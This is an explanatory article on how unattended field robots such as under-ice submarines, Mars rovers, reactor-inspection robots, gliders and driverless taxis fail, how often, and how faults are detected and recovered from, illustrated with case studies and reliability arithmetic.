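# Autonomous robots in the field: recovery, shutdown and accountability when they fail

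## Field robots without constant supervision: the basic terms

A field robot is a mobile machine that senses, decides and acts outside a factory or laboratory. Examples include planetary rovers, underwater vehicles, drones, inspection machines in contaminated buildings and driverless taxis. Many work for hours or months while nobody watches, and some work in places no person can enter. Like any machine, they break down, so someone must decide beforehand what the robot will do next, who can help it, how to recover it and who pays for any damage.

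Sometimes operators can do very little when a robot fails. Researchers at the University of Gothenburg used Ran, a seven-metre unmanned submarine, to map the underside of the floating edges of Antarctic glaciers. The ice there is 200 to 500 metres thick, and under it Ran had no continuous contact with its ship. The team programmed a route, put Ran in the water and waited at a meeting point. Early in 2024, on the last planned dive of an expedition, Ran did not appear. The university's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier* reports that the icebreaker broke off its journey home and the crew searched unsuccessfully with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones. By then the batteries were dead. Anna Wåhlin, who led the project, said they knew only that something unexpected had happened under the ice. The university's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way* dates the loss to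 January 2024, but the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, the research programme that Ran was part of, gives the first weekend of February and names the Dotson Ice Shelf as the submarine's likely location.

### Fault, failure, safe state, restoration, retrieval

A *fault* is a defect in a part or a program, and a *failure* is the robot not doing what it should as a result. Ran clearly failed, since it missed the meeting point, but its fault is unknown. There may not have been one in the ordinary sense. Every motor and sensor could have worked while the vehicle drove into a pocket of ice that nobody had mapped. In that case the defect, if it counts as one, was that the program had no way to get the vehicle out. Thierauf and Scheutz allow for such cases in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*. They sorted dive reports from about 450 deployments of Sentry, a deep-sea research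 vehicle that the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution runs, and their list of causes includes the environment and human error as well as hardware and software.

A *safe state* is a condition the robot can hold with acceptable risk to people, surroundings and itself. These interests can conflict. Ran, inoperative beneath the shelf, endangers no one on the icebreaker, but the machine, which cost a Swedish foundation 38 million kronor, is a total loss. Road-vehicle standards use the term *minimal risk condition* for the stopped, stable state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot finish its trip.

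*Restoration* means getting a faulty robot working again, either through its own actions or remotely. *Retrieval* means physically bringing back or removing a robot that cannot return. In practice they differ mainly in cost, because restoration takes software and perhaps a radio link, while retrieval takes a person with a truck or ship.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 gives a rough idea of how common restoration and retrieval are. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, had 829 cars operating in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that its fleet made 1,593 stops there of two minutes or longer that met the commission's definition of a stop the car cannot end without outside help. More than 96% of them ended with the car driving on by itself, and people retrieved the car in the rest. That means at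 most 63 retrievals, which is consistent with the count of at least 63 by the county's transportation authority, the SFCTA. The SFCTA also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have confused stops with vehicles. The 96% probably overstates restoration somewhat, because Waymo pointed out that the total may include cars held up by ordinary congestion, which needed no restoration.

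### Three things people call autonomy

*Unattended operation* means that no person is watching the robot continuously or able to take over immediately. It is easy to confuse with autonomy, which people use to mean at least three separate properties: acting without commands, acting with nobody watching, and acting beyond anyone's physical reach. A robot can have one of these without the others.

In 2011 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) sent a robot called Quince into its wrecked Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. A person drove it through a cable because, as Nuclear Engineering International explained, it could not receive wireless signals inside the reactor buildings. On 20 October 2011 it climbed to the top floor of unit 2 to measure radiation, damaged the cable on the way back, and stopped permanently on the third floor. Quince needed commands and had people watching, so it was barely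 autonomous by either of those tests. But it was out of reach, and that was all that mattered once the cable failed. Remote control has remained the norm at the plant. The robot in ABC News' *Robot starts 2nd mission to retrieve debris*, which went in to collect small pieces of melted fuel in April 2025, also has human operators.

A Waymo taxi is nearly the opposite. It drives without commands, and no person watches it continuously on a screen. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. They answer requests from a car's software, which can reject their advice. An undated Waymo help page tells riders that "we monitor all of our active cars", which can also be true if computers do the monitoring and people step in only after an alert. The taxi is also within physical reach, since anyone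 can walk up to it, and a police officer on the phone with the company can drive it away.

Ran had all three properties. It followed a stored route without commands, nobody could watch it, and nobody could reach it. The last two matter more for the study of failure, because acting without commands mostly describes how well a robot copes while things go right. Thierauf and Scheutz similarly point out that robots under water or in space usually cannot rely on an operator to step in, and that their onboard recovery routines are often fixed responses to failures the developers anticipated.

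### Five settings compared

*Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy* (Kunze, Hawes and colleagues, 2018) uses "field" only for farms, forests, mines and building sites, and treats space, sea, air and road as separate domains. A wider sense that covers all of these is more useful for discussing failures, because the same questions arise in every domain, even though the answers differ enormously. These questions are how long it takes people to learn of the failure, how long they take to reach the robot, and who can be harmed in the meantime.

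| Setting | Delay in communication, one way | Time for a person to arrive | Who or what can come to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover | About 3 to 22 minutes | No one can come | The rover and its mission |
| Underwater vehicle beneath ice | No continuous link; news may have to wait until it surfaces | A ship can wait at the edge; no one can follow | The vehicle and its data |
| Drone | Usually well under a second, while the link holds | Often longer than the flight can last | People below, other aircraft |
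| Inspection robot in a reactor building | Negligible by cable; no contact if the cable breaks | Minutes on foot, but radiation may forbid it | Workers who go in after it |
| Driverless taxi | About 0.15 to 0.25 seconds | Minutes normally, far longer in a citywide emergency | Passengers, other road users, people waiting for an ambulance |

Mars is between roughly 55 and 400 million kilometres from Earth, and radio signals travel 300,000 kilometres a second. An operator on Earth therefore sees a wheel start to slip at least three minutes late, and the command to stop takes at least another three minutes to arrive, so nobody steers a rover live. Kunze and colleagues describe how NASA's Opportunity rover, which had passed its 5,000th day on Mars when they wrote, operated under this delay. Planning software drafted a schedule for the day, scientists on Earth refined it, and the rover used stereo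 cameras to find its own way over the ground.

A robot under ice can be hard to reach even when it is not far away. On a 2022 campaign under the same ice shelf where it later vanished, Ran covered over 1,000 kilometres in 27 days and went 17 kilometres into the cavity, according to the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration. Seventeen kilometres is a short drive on land, but a robot that far under the ice cannot report trouble, whereas a rover on another planet can do so after a delay of some minutes.

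Kunze and colleagues call energy the fundamental obstacle to long drone flights, and a small battery-powered drone typically carries enough for some tens of minutes. The flight will end before a technician can drive to the site, so the technician's speed is nearly irrelevant. It matters much more whether the flight ends over an empty field or a crowd.

In the reactor building, a person could walk to the robot in minutes. Nuclear Engineering International gave Quince's last readings as 9 millisieverts an hour on the first floor and 40 on the third. International guidance limits radiation workers to an average of 20 millisieverts a year, so half an hour beside the stranded machine would use up a year's allowance. That dose would restrict a retrieval without ruling it out, but radiation deeper inside the plant is high enough to keep people out. In 2016 it still kept them away from the melted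 fuel, and five robots had gone into the reactors and not come back, Fortune (2016) reported.

The taxi has the best figures of the five, and they show that the delay on the link is a poor guide to how long a robot waits for an answer. Waymo puts the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A letter from Senator Markey's office about remote operators cites research in which delays as small as 300 milliseconds made driving worse. A question and its answer cross the link twice, so the round trip alone takes Waymo's agents about 300 milliseconds or more. Waymo's defence is that its agents advise and do not drive. This seems fair but limited, since a late answer then keeps the car standing still for longer. But in the San Francisco blackout, the wait came from the queue of requests. From about 5 p.m., cars at dark traffic lights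 sent far more requests for confirmation than usual, responses slowed, and some of the cars stayed where they were.

Arrival times also lengthened during the blackout. Waymo's help page promises roadside staff "within a few minutes", and ABC7 News' *Robotaxis may start charging fares 24/7 in San Francisco* gives the company's 2023 average as 10 minutes. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that when a Waymo blocked an ambulance after a shooting in Austin, an officer moved the car, and the whole episode took under three minutes by the company's account. These are company figures for more or less ordinary days. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) provides the city's own records of the blackout. A disabled Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late to a person who had never been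 near a driverless taxi. Another car delayed a transit vehicle by 41 minutes. One member of the emergency staff spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline for first responders, mostly on hold. The agency admits that its records undercount and that it cannot always separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational

Engineers have two broad answers to a failure they cannot prevent. One is a *fail-safe* design, in which the failure leads to a safe state. Some deep-diving vehicles, for example, carry a steel weight held by an electromagnet. If the power dies, the magnet releases the weight and the vehicle floats up to where a ship can find it, even if nothing on board still works.

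A *fail-operational* design keeps enough function after a fault for the robot to continue. Strictly, engineers use the term only for spare capacity added on purpose, such as a second steering motor that takes over from the first. Sentry's 510th dive is an example in the looser sense. A methane sensor mounted on the outside of the vehicle caused uneven drag, which made Sentry hard to control above 0.6 metres a second. It still surveyed at all the planned heights, though on wandering tracks, and surfaced on time. This was partly luck, because the fault did not affect the thrusters or navigation. The operators limited the speed on later dives.

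A robot's location determines which of the two it needs. Under an ice shelf, dropping the weight would pin the vehicle against the ice above, so it has to stay operational at least until it reaches open water. The University of Gothenburg says Ran's successor, due in the winter of 2026/2027, will have more robust decision support for emergencies.

### Why the factory answer does not carry over

A fault in an industrial robot arm is easy to handle. Someone cuts the power, the arm stops inside its fence, and a technician walks over to repair it. Kunze and colleagues left factories and warehouses out of their survey for a related reason. Robots there last a long time largely because people have built surroundings that are fully known and mostly under the system's control.

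The factory answer depends on a motionless machine being harmless and on a technician being close by. The reactor robot is harmless when it stops, but no technician is close by. A drone that loses power falls. A rover that loses power also loses its heaters and its radio, which was the only means of restoring it. A taxi can stop easily, but it has no fence around it and may block a lane that a fire engine needs. During heavy rain in San Francisco in November 2026, one Waymo stopped in a flooded crosswalk and another idled in the middle of a road with instructions for its rider to stay inside, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). An emergency stop, which halts hazardous motion and overrides the robot's normal control, would not have helped because the cars were already stationary.

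A failure in the field tends to pass through more stages than one in a factory: fault, detection, safe state, help, stop, retrieval, investigation and liability. Not every case goes through all of them. Ran's ended with a failed retrieval, and an insurance payment took the place of investigation and liability. The San Francisco blackout has reached the investigation stage. The traffic lights lost power, the cars detected it, and some of them stood still and requested help that came late. At 5:55 p.m. the company stopped the service, and people collected the cars that could not drive on. In January 2026 a judge at the state commission began asking what had caused the stoppages. The liability stage would cover who is responsible for a 40-minute delay to an ambulance.

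## How often field robots fail and what breaks

Engineers usually express how often a machine fails as its *mean time between failures* (MTBF), which is total operating time divided by the number of failures in that time. If ten robots run for 1,000 hours each and fail five times in total, their MTBF is 2,000 hours. Most robots will fail sooner than that, so the MTBF should not be read as the time one robot will last.

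### From MTBF to survival and availability

Suppose a robot is equally likely to fail in any hour, no matter how long it has already run. Then its chance of working for a time t without a failure is

R(t) = exp(−t / MTBF)

When t equals the MTBF, R is about 37%, so nearly two in three robots fail before they reach their MTBF. If the invented robot, with its MTBF of 2,000 hours, runs unattended for a year (8,760 hours), the exponent is −4.38 and the chance of no failure is about 1.3%. To have a 90% chance, it would need an MTBF of about 83,000 hours, or nine and a half years of continuous running. With an MTBF of 2,000 hours, it has a 92% chance of getting through a week.

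The cost of a failure depends on how long the robot stays broken. *Availability* is the share of time in which the robot is able to work:

Availability = MTBF / (MTBF + repair time)

Repair time here includes the wait for someone to arrive. With an MTBF of 2,000 hours and a one-hour repair, availability is 99.95%. If the technician needs 30 days to get there, the same robot's availability drops to about 74%. On Mars or under an ice shelf, a failure that nobody can fix remotely is permanent, so survival probability is more useful than availability.

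### When the failure rate changes

The survival formula assumes a constant failure rate, and real machines often break that assumption at both ends of their lives. A bad crimp or a wrong setting tends to show up in the first hours. Bearings, seals and batteries wear out much later. Engineers handle this with a more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution:

R(t) = exp(−(t / η)^β)

Here η sets the time scale and β sets the shape. The failure rate falls as the robot runs if β is below 1 and rises if β is above 1. If β = 1, the rate is constant and the formula reduces to the previous one.

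How the failure rate changes over time affects what an operator should do. If the rate falls, it makes sense to run the robot for a while near people who can repair it, and fix whatever breaks before sending it away. If the rate rises, it makes sense to replace old parts before they fail. If the rate is constant, neither helps much, because a part that has survived a thousand hours is as likely to fail as a new one.

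How often a robot fails also depends on where it operates, so a mean time between failures measured on a smooth floor is a poor guide to how often the same robot will fail on rubble. *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability*, a report from Carnegie Mellon University, extends the mean time to failure to account for operating conditions.

### Ground robots: what counts as a failure, and on which clock

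Early studies found that ground robots failed often. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) drew on 10 studies covering 15 models of unmanned ground vehicle in search and rescue or military use. One study came from the rescue work at the World Trade Center, another followed 13 robots in regular use for two years, and the other eight were field tests. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004), a master's thesis, classified 44 failures from 13 studies and put the mean time between failures at 6 to 20 hours, depending on what counted as a failure. *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) gives the same range. If failures occur at a constant rate, a robot in that range has a 26% to 67% chance of finishing an eight-hour shift without one.

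Those robots are more than twenty years old, so their MTBF is mainly of historical interest. The dependence on criteria is still a problem, as a much more recent deployment shows. *AutoInspect* (Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues, 2024) describes the team's inspection software running on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. The robot spent 35 days in February and March 2024 in the torus hall of the Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion reactor in Oxfordshire. Twice a day it walked a route with seven inspection points, where it took images and measured temperature, humidity and gamma radiation. It completed 81 missions and walked 15 kilometres.

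The team counted 16 interventions, defined as any change a person made to the system's state. Ten were minor, such as edits to the map or a harmless logging error. One was serious, and five required restarting the entire software or the hardware. Excluding the minor ones, the mean time between interventions was 140 hours.

The 140-hour figure counts calendar hours, which makes it look like a large improvement on 6 to 20 hours. The robot spent only 19.5 hours on its missions, and a person had to step in about once every 3.3 of those hours. Neither measure really suits the fault that caused all five restarts, because the risk depended on how often people reconnected. The process manager, the program operators used to start and stop the others, sometimes shut down every software component when an operator reconnected. Operators reconnected often at JET because building and maintenance work kept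 changing the schedule. At a site where the schedule doesn't change, the same robot might have run for months without the problem.

Counting interventions also misses some failures. The same team had earlier run the robot for 49 days at a test facility, where it completed 673 of the 730 inspection actions it attempted. If every uncompleted action counts as a failure, the robot failed 57 times in 13 hours of activity, or about once every 14 minutes. Most of these failures were presumably trivial, since they required no intervention. The team logged 13 interventions there that were more than minor and reported a mean of 78 hours between them, although 49 days divided by 13 is about 90 hours.

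During a long run at the test facility, heat built up in the computer and slowed the processor, which exposed a bug in the software that tracks the robot's position. A short trial could not have revealed this fault. The longest stretch without a serious intervention was 14 days at the test facility and 15 at JET. The indoor robots of the STRANDS project, which Kunze and colleagues surveyed, ran for up to 28 days uninterrupted.

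### Underwater gliders: customers and builders

There is more data on failures of underwater gliders. A glider has no propeller and sinks and rises by changing its buoyancy. Its wings turn part of that movement into forward travel at about a kilometre an hour. *Underwater Glider Reliability and Implications for Survey Design* (Brito, Smeed and Griffiths, 2014) uses reports from 12 European laboratories that had bought their gliders rather than developed them. Between 2008 and 2012, 56 gliders made 205 missions. Technical problems ended 63 missions early, and ten gliders never came back.

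The planned missions varied from days to months, so a simple success rate would mislead. A glider that its crew picked up on schedule after 20 days doesn't show whether it would have lasted 60. The Kaplan–Meier estimator accounts for this by calculating a survival rate for each stage from only the gliders still in the water, then multiplying those rates. If 100 gliders set out, 2 fail in the first week, 38 finish as planned, and 3 of the remaining 60 fail in the second week, the chance of surviving both weeks is 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%.

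This method gives a deep-diving glider roughly a 50% chance of completing 90 days without ending early, and a shallow one a 59% chance of completing 30. Gliders can carry enough energy for several months, so breakdowns, rather than energy supply, limited mission length. Outright loss was rarer, with about 97% of deep gliders and 90% of shallow ones expected to return from a 30-day mission, though these estimates have large uncertainty because they are based on ten losses.

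The failure rate was higher in the first 15 days for deep gliders and the first 5 for shallow ones, and roughly constant after that. Assuming a constant rate from the start would make predictions for long missions too pessimistic. The deep gliders had 47 missions end prematurely in about 4,800 days at sea, a mean time between failures of 102 days. At a constant rate, that implies a 41% chance of surviving 90 days, but the estimate based on when the failures actually occurred is about 50%. The average is strongly affected by early failures because many of the missions were short.

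The developers of Spray, a rival glider, thought this picture much too pessimistic. *Spray Underwater Glider Operations* (Rudnick, Davis and Sherman, 2016) reports on 297 missions, run mostly from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California. The gliders had an 83% chance of going 100 days without a critical problem, or 95% counting only losses and problems that left the glider uncontrollable.

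Some of the gap comes from how missions and problems were counted. Rudnick and colleagues left out 66 missions shorter than five days. Of these, 38 were deliberate short tests. In the other 28, which they call infant mortality, the crew saw signs of trouble and retrieved the glider. If those 28 count as failures, the 83% falls to about 76%. Their definition of a critical problem also excludes broken sensors and heavy growth of marine life on the hull. A problem did not always spoil the mission. The longest mission lasted 375 days because the tail fin came off, probably in fishing gear, and the glider kept drifting and taking measurements until a research ship happened to be nearby.

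Still, the Scripps figure of 76% over 100 days is far better than the European figure of 50% over 90. The rest of the difference probably comes from who ran the gliders and where. The Scripps team had built Spray, so it could fix design flaws as they appeared, and it often worked off the Californian coast, within reach of a small boat. In the European survey, five of the ten lost gliders disappeared in polar waters, where rescue is difficult. A laboratory buying its first glider would be wise to plan with a figure closer to the European one.

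### Expert estimates for Autosub3

Nobody has a record like this for long dives under ice shelves. The National Oceanography Centre in Southampton still needed to estimate the risk before it sent Autosub3, a 3.6-tonne underwater vehicle, beneath the Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica in January 2009. Autosub3's predecessor had disappeared under another ice shelf in 2005. *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) describes how the centre used expert opinion in place of the missing statistics.

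Brito and Griffiths began with 67 faults from earlier missions in open water. The mean time between failures on those missions was only 5.4 hours, partly because most of them were trials meant to strain the vehicle, and the figure counts faults of any severity. Experts estimated how likely each fault would be to cause the loss of the vehicle if it happened under an ice shelf. Eight outside experts judged 63 of the faults, and three in-house engineers judged the rest. Brito and Griffiths then entered the estimates into a modified Kaplan–Meier estimator, in which a fault with a 40% chance of causing a loss counts as 0.4 of a lost vehicle.

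The experts disagreed a lot. Averaged over all the faults, the least worried expert put the chance of loss under an ice shelf at 7%, and the most worried put it at 39%. Brito and Griffiths grouped the experts into optimists and pessimists and kept a separate estimate for each group. For the full scientific programme without sea ice, the chance of losing Autosub3 was 53% according to the optimists and 86% according to the pessimists. The centre's director was prepared to accept 20%. Even for the smallest programme, the risk was 26% to 56%, while the accepted level was 10%.

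Two changes lowered the calculated risk. Engineers redesigned an actuator that had failed on an earlier mission, and Brito and Griffiths removed its faults from the data. The crew would also monitor the vehicle for the first 28 to 48 kilometres of each mission, depending on the programme, before letting it continue under the ice. Monitoring helps because this vehicle's failure rate falls with distance. On the optimists' figures, the risk was about 10% over the first 30 kilometres and 2% over the next 70. For gliders, whose failure rate is nearly constant after the first days, Brito and colleagues think the same precaution would achieve less. The new calculation also assumed ten short trial missions without a fault, which had not yet taken place.

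Autosub3 covered 510 kilometres under the ice in eight missions. On the fifth, it hit the ice 55 kilometres in and was damaged, but still reached the meeting point. The in-house experts judged that such an incident had a 58% chance of ending in loss. With this incident included, the fitted Weibull curve had a shape parameter of 0.57, and Brito and Griffiths put the risk at about 5% for each of two further missions with 100 kilometres under the ice. The director approved both missions, and the vehicle returned from each. However, the curve gives 5% only if the 100 kilometres include the 48 monitored kilometres. If all 100 came after monitoring, it gives about 8% per mission.

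A successful campaign does little to confirm these estimates, because even if the original 53% had been right, the vehicle would have returned almost half the time. Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010), in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, accept that such assessments rest on subjective judgement as much as on statistics. The estimates are probably more useful for comparing plans, such as a mission with monitoring and one without, than as actual odds.

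### What breaks

There is no standard list of causes of failure. *Failure Modes and Reliability Analysis of Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) divides a vehicle by function into propulsion, navigation, communication, power, environmental sensing and emergency systems. This covers failures of parts but leaves out causes involving people and surroundings. The eight groups below cover most of the causes in the field data.

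| Cause | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Six battery or power failures in 42 missions of one glider make | Brito and colleagues |
| Mobility | A flooded actuator left Autosub3's stern plane stuck as it tried to dive | Brito and Griffiths |
| Sensors | 27 of 297 Spray missions ended with a sensor problem as the main one | Rudnick and colleagues |
| Computing | Heat slowed the inspection robot's processor | Staniaszek and colleagues |
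| Communication | Wireless links in cities had too little range and bandwidth | Carlson |
| Software | The process manager at JET shut down every component | Staniaszek and colleagues |
| Environment | Marine growth severely hampered the glider on eight Spray missions | Rudnick and colleagues |
| Human error | 10% of Autosub3's faults, against 22% for its predecessor | Brito and Griffiths |

The most common failures differ by type of robot. Carlson found that control systems and effectors (the parts a robot uses to move or handle things) caused the most physical failures in ground robots. Among human failures, slips (carrying out the right intention wrongly) were more common than mistakes (having the wrong intention). In gliders, leaks were the most common failure, with 15 cases, ahead of power failures and faulty buoyancy pumps.

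A single failure can belong in several groups. On one trial, Autosub3 spent most of a mission going round in circles because a new rudder actuator had overheated and melted its own wires. Someone had set the current limit at 3 amps instead of 0.3. Cable ties held the wires tightly against the case, tape kept the heat in, and the wires were not rated for high temperatures. None of this explained why the motor drew so much current. The failure could count as a mobility, power or human failure. The glider leaks could also fit several groups. Fourteen of the 15 occurred in Slocum gliders, which owners often open themselves, while the other main make is usually serviced by its manufacturer. Brito and colleagues suggest that frequent opening disturbs the rubber seals.

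Failures with the same cause can also differ in severity. In two of the studies Carlson reviewed, people in the field could repair two-thirds of the failures. In *Robot Vitals and Robot Health*, Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou (2022) list sensor noise, faulty wheel encoders, lost communication and sudden drops in power among the causes of such repairable failures, and warn that the failures can become terminal if neglected for long enough.

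### The missing record of lost robots

Most of this evidence comes from robots that returned, which probably distorts it. Power-supply problems rank last by frequency among Autosub3's faults, yet Chen and colleagues cite studies that attribute over half of all losses of autonomous underwater vehicles to power failures. The vehicles differ, so the comparison is loose, but a biased record would produce this pattern. Autosub3 returned after all 67 faults that the experts judged, so the list could not have included a fault that always destroys the vehicle.

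When a robot does not come back, people have to infer the cause from its last messages, if it sent any. In the European glider survey, ten gliders disappeared, but only four failures had no known cause. If operators counted every loss as a failure, they must have named a cause for at least six gliders they could not examine. Brito and colleagues assumed all the diagnoses were correct.

Statistics can also omit some losses. Rudnick and colleagues report nine lost gliders, but that figure covers only missions longer than five days and leaves out at least one glider that vanished almost immediately.

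Profiling floats are simple drifting instruments that rise and sink to measure the ocean. Brito and colleagues report that in 2001, only 20% of the floats of one model could meet their target of 150 cycles over four years. The root causes were hard to identify because nobody could recover the faulty floats. Research institutes and the manufacturer eventually traced part of the problem to the batteries, where one damaged cell set off a chain reaction that ruined the others in its pack.

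### Why spare parts and spare robots help less than expected

The float's battery pack had many cells, but one fault disabled them all. In a *common-cause failure*, a single cause disables several parts or robots at once, which undermines the usual argument for redundancy. Suppose a robot has two computers, each with a 1% chance of failing on a mission. If the failures are independent, both fail on one mission in 10,000. But if one failure in ten comes from something they share, such as a power supply or a bug, both fail on about one mission in 1,000. Adding a third identical computer on the same supply would barely lower that rate.

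As a remedy, the floats' manufacturer put a diode between cells so that a damaged cell could not harm its neighbour. At JET, a second copy of the navigation software would not have helped, because the process manager would have shut down both copies.

Brito and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one glider in a fleet of N survives as 1 − p^N, where p is each glider's probability of failing. They find that ten deep gliders are enough for a 95% chance of covering one location for 180 days without replacements. For 360 days, two successive groups of ten would have a 92% chance. Four gliders at a time on 25-day missions would have a 93% chance, which would require only eight gliders in total but 14 exchanges during the year.

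These figures assume that the gliders fail independently. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared defect, perhaps a bad batch of batteries or a faulty software update, disables every glider. The 95% for ten gliders then drops to about 86%, and adding more gliders with the same defect risk can't raise it above 90%. Adding gliders of different makes would help more than adding more of the same make.

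Driverless taxis are even more exposed, because a company's cars typically share software, streets and remote staff. During the San Francisco blackout, putting more Waymos on the road could only have lengthened the queue of requests for remote help.

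## How a robot detects a fault and restores itself

A robot must deal with a fault itself if no spare robot is available or the spare has the same defect. It has to detect the fault, isolate the cause, and restore as much normal function as it can.

Sentry's record suggests that missions usually succeed despite a fault. Thierauf and Scheutz found a departure from the plan in 192 of 445 dives (43%), but 421 dives (95%) still met their main scientific goals. These figures combine Sentry's own recoveries with those its operators made, so they don't show how much Sentry did alone. The classification is also somewhat rough. Two language models sorted the reports and agreed on 264 of 387 cases, and the researchers settled the rest by hand.

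In *Execution Monitoring for Long-Term Autonomous Mobile Robots in Outdoor Scenarios*, Bohne and Kisliuk distinguish between problems the robot recognises and solves, problems it recognises but calls an operator to solve, and problems it never recognises. The last kind is the worst because the robot can neither solve nor report them.

### Watchdogs, heartbeats and limit checks

A *watchdog timer* is a clock that restarts or stops a system unless its software resets the clock regularly. Suppose the clock allows two seconds and the control program resets it every half second. If the program freezes, the resets stop, the clock runs out, and a circuit restarts the computer. This works regardless of why the program froze. But a program that keeps running and produces nonsense may still reset the clock on time, in which case the watchdog won't detect the fault.

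A *heartbeat signal* is a message repeated at fixed intervals whose absence counts as a fault. *Lessons Learned Developing an Assembly System for WRS 2020 Assembly Challenge* (Naik, Parashar and colleagues, 2021) describes the use of heartbeats on a pair of factory-style robot arms. A monitoring program received them from every arm, gripper and camera, and restarted any component that had failed. The team often did not fix the root cause, because it had no access to the code or because finding the bug would have taken too long. The program that carried out the plan ran separately, so it could resume after a restart. Heartbeats show only that a component is running, so a camera with mud on its lens would still send them on time.

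A *limit check* compares a reading with a fixed bound. Reeves and Neilson, in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, describe one for NASA's rovers Spirit and Opportunity, in which operators end all science and engineering activities if free memory drops to 800 kilobytes. Limit checks need few resources and are easy to understand, but they miss any fault that leaves the reading within bounds, such as a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees.

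### Comparing measurements with predictions

A robot can detect subtler faults if it predicts what a sensor should read. The difference is the *residual*:

residual = measurement − prediction

The robot raises an alarm if the size of the residual exceeds a threshold. Suppose the wheels have turned far enough to carry the robot 10 metres, but satellite positioning measures only 7. The residual is 7 − 10 = −3 metres, which sets off an alarm if the threshold is 1 metre. The wheels may have slipped, or the satellite receiver may be wrong, and the robot can't tell which from the residual alone. The residual also stays small if the same error affects both the measurement and the prediction.

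Bohne and Kisliuk included a check of this sort in a simulated farm robot. They ran ten five-hour trials and injected an average of nearly 14 problems into each. The monitor responded as expected in about 96% of cases. Most of the errors were false alarms from oversensitive checks on the robot's position, and both problems it missed were mismatches between the distances measured by the wheels and by satellite. Two trials ended early because the robot could not dock with its charger, even though the monitor had recognised the problem.

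Choosing the threshold is hard because a robot makes so many checks. Suppose healthy residuals follow a normal distribution and the robot checks one independent reading every second. A threshold of three standard deviations gives a false alarm in 0.27% of checks, or nearly ten an hour. To get one false alarm in 1,000 hours, the threshold must be slightly above five standard deviations. A fault that shifts the reading by three standard deviations then takes about a minute on average to set off the alarm, and a fault that shifts it by one takes about 16 hours.

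### Learning where perception fails

Nobody can list every scene that a robot's cameras will misjudge, such as a shiny floor or a blank wall, so a check for these errors is difficult to write. *The Quest For "Always-On" Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2019) describes a monitor that learns to recognize such scenes from examples. The robot estimates distances from a pair of cameras, and for part of the time it also carries a second sensor. If the two sources lead to different plans for avoiding obstacles, the software labels the relevant parts of the image as unreliable. A model trained on these labels can predict where the cameras will fail, even without the second sensor.

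The researchers trained a separate model for each of two vision programs, since different programs fail in different scenes. The method can't learn about an error that both sensors make, and there is little reason to trust it in surroundings very different from those in its training data.

Newer monitors use models that interpret both images and language, which makes them more flexible but often slow. *Goal-oriented Communication for Fast and Robust Robotic Fault Detection and Recovery* (2026) cites an earlier system that received only one image a second in real-world tests. At that rate, a robot moving at one metre a second travels a metre between images.

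All of these methods struggle to detect when a robot competently performs the wrong task. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) argues that robots cannot detect some of their own failures, such as misunderstood instructions. If a robot fetches the wrong cup without dropping it, every residual may be close to zero.

### What false alarms cost

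Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of every 1,000 hours. A monitor catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of healthy hours. This sounds excellent, but about half of its alarms are false, as the numbers for a million hours show:

| | Hours | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With a fault | 1,000 | 990 |
| Healthy | 999,000 | 999 |

Only 990 of the 1,989 alarms are real, because healthy hours so outnumber faulty ones that even a tiny error rate produces about as many false alarms as real ones.

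If every alarm ends the mission, false alarms are as disruptive as the faults. A 30-day mission has a 49% chance of passing without a fault, but only a 24% chance of passing without an alarm. Whether the monitor is worth using depends on how much harm a fault would do. If any undetected fault destroys the robot, and the robot always gets home after an alarm, the monitor cuts the risk of loss from 51% to about 0.4%. If the robot's faults are mostly harmless, the monitor would ruin more missions than it saved.

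One remedy for false alarms is to require a second check to confirm each alarm. If the second check is independent and has the same error rates as the first, a million hours produce about 980 real alarms and one false one. Two checks that rely on the same sensor aren't independent, though, so most of the benefit could disappear. The other remedy is to choose a response that does little harm if the alarm is false. For example, a healthy robot that pauses and tries again loses only a few seconds.

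### Isolating the cause

An alarm rarely identifies the fault that triggered it. Thierauf and Scheutz give the example of a sensor that consistently fails partway through a dive. Because the failure coincides with depth, the sensor may have flooded and need repair, but someone may also have configured it to turn off after a certain time, in which case the setting needs to be changed. They propose recording the cause, conditions and effect of each failure so that planning software can avoid those conditions on later missions.

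A robot could also run an experiment, such as leaving the sensor on for the same length of time in shallow water. In *Self-Debugging Robots*, Thierauf and Scheutz describe a framework in which the robot generates hypotheses about its faults and chooses actions to test them.

In *RoboDx*, Dan (2026) tested how well language models isolate faults in the navigation software of a simulated robot. The models could not see the code, but they had a list of possible causes and a limited budget for measurements, such as a drive along a straight line. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, named the cause in 32 of 44 tasks with one fault. It named both causes in only 10 of 50 tasks with two faults. The models were not told that there could be two faults, which may explain part of the gap.

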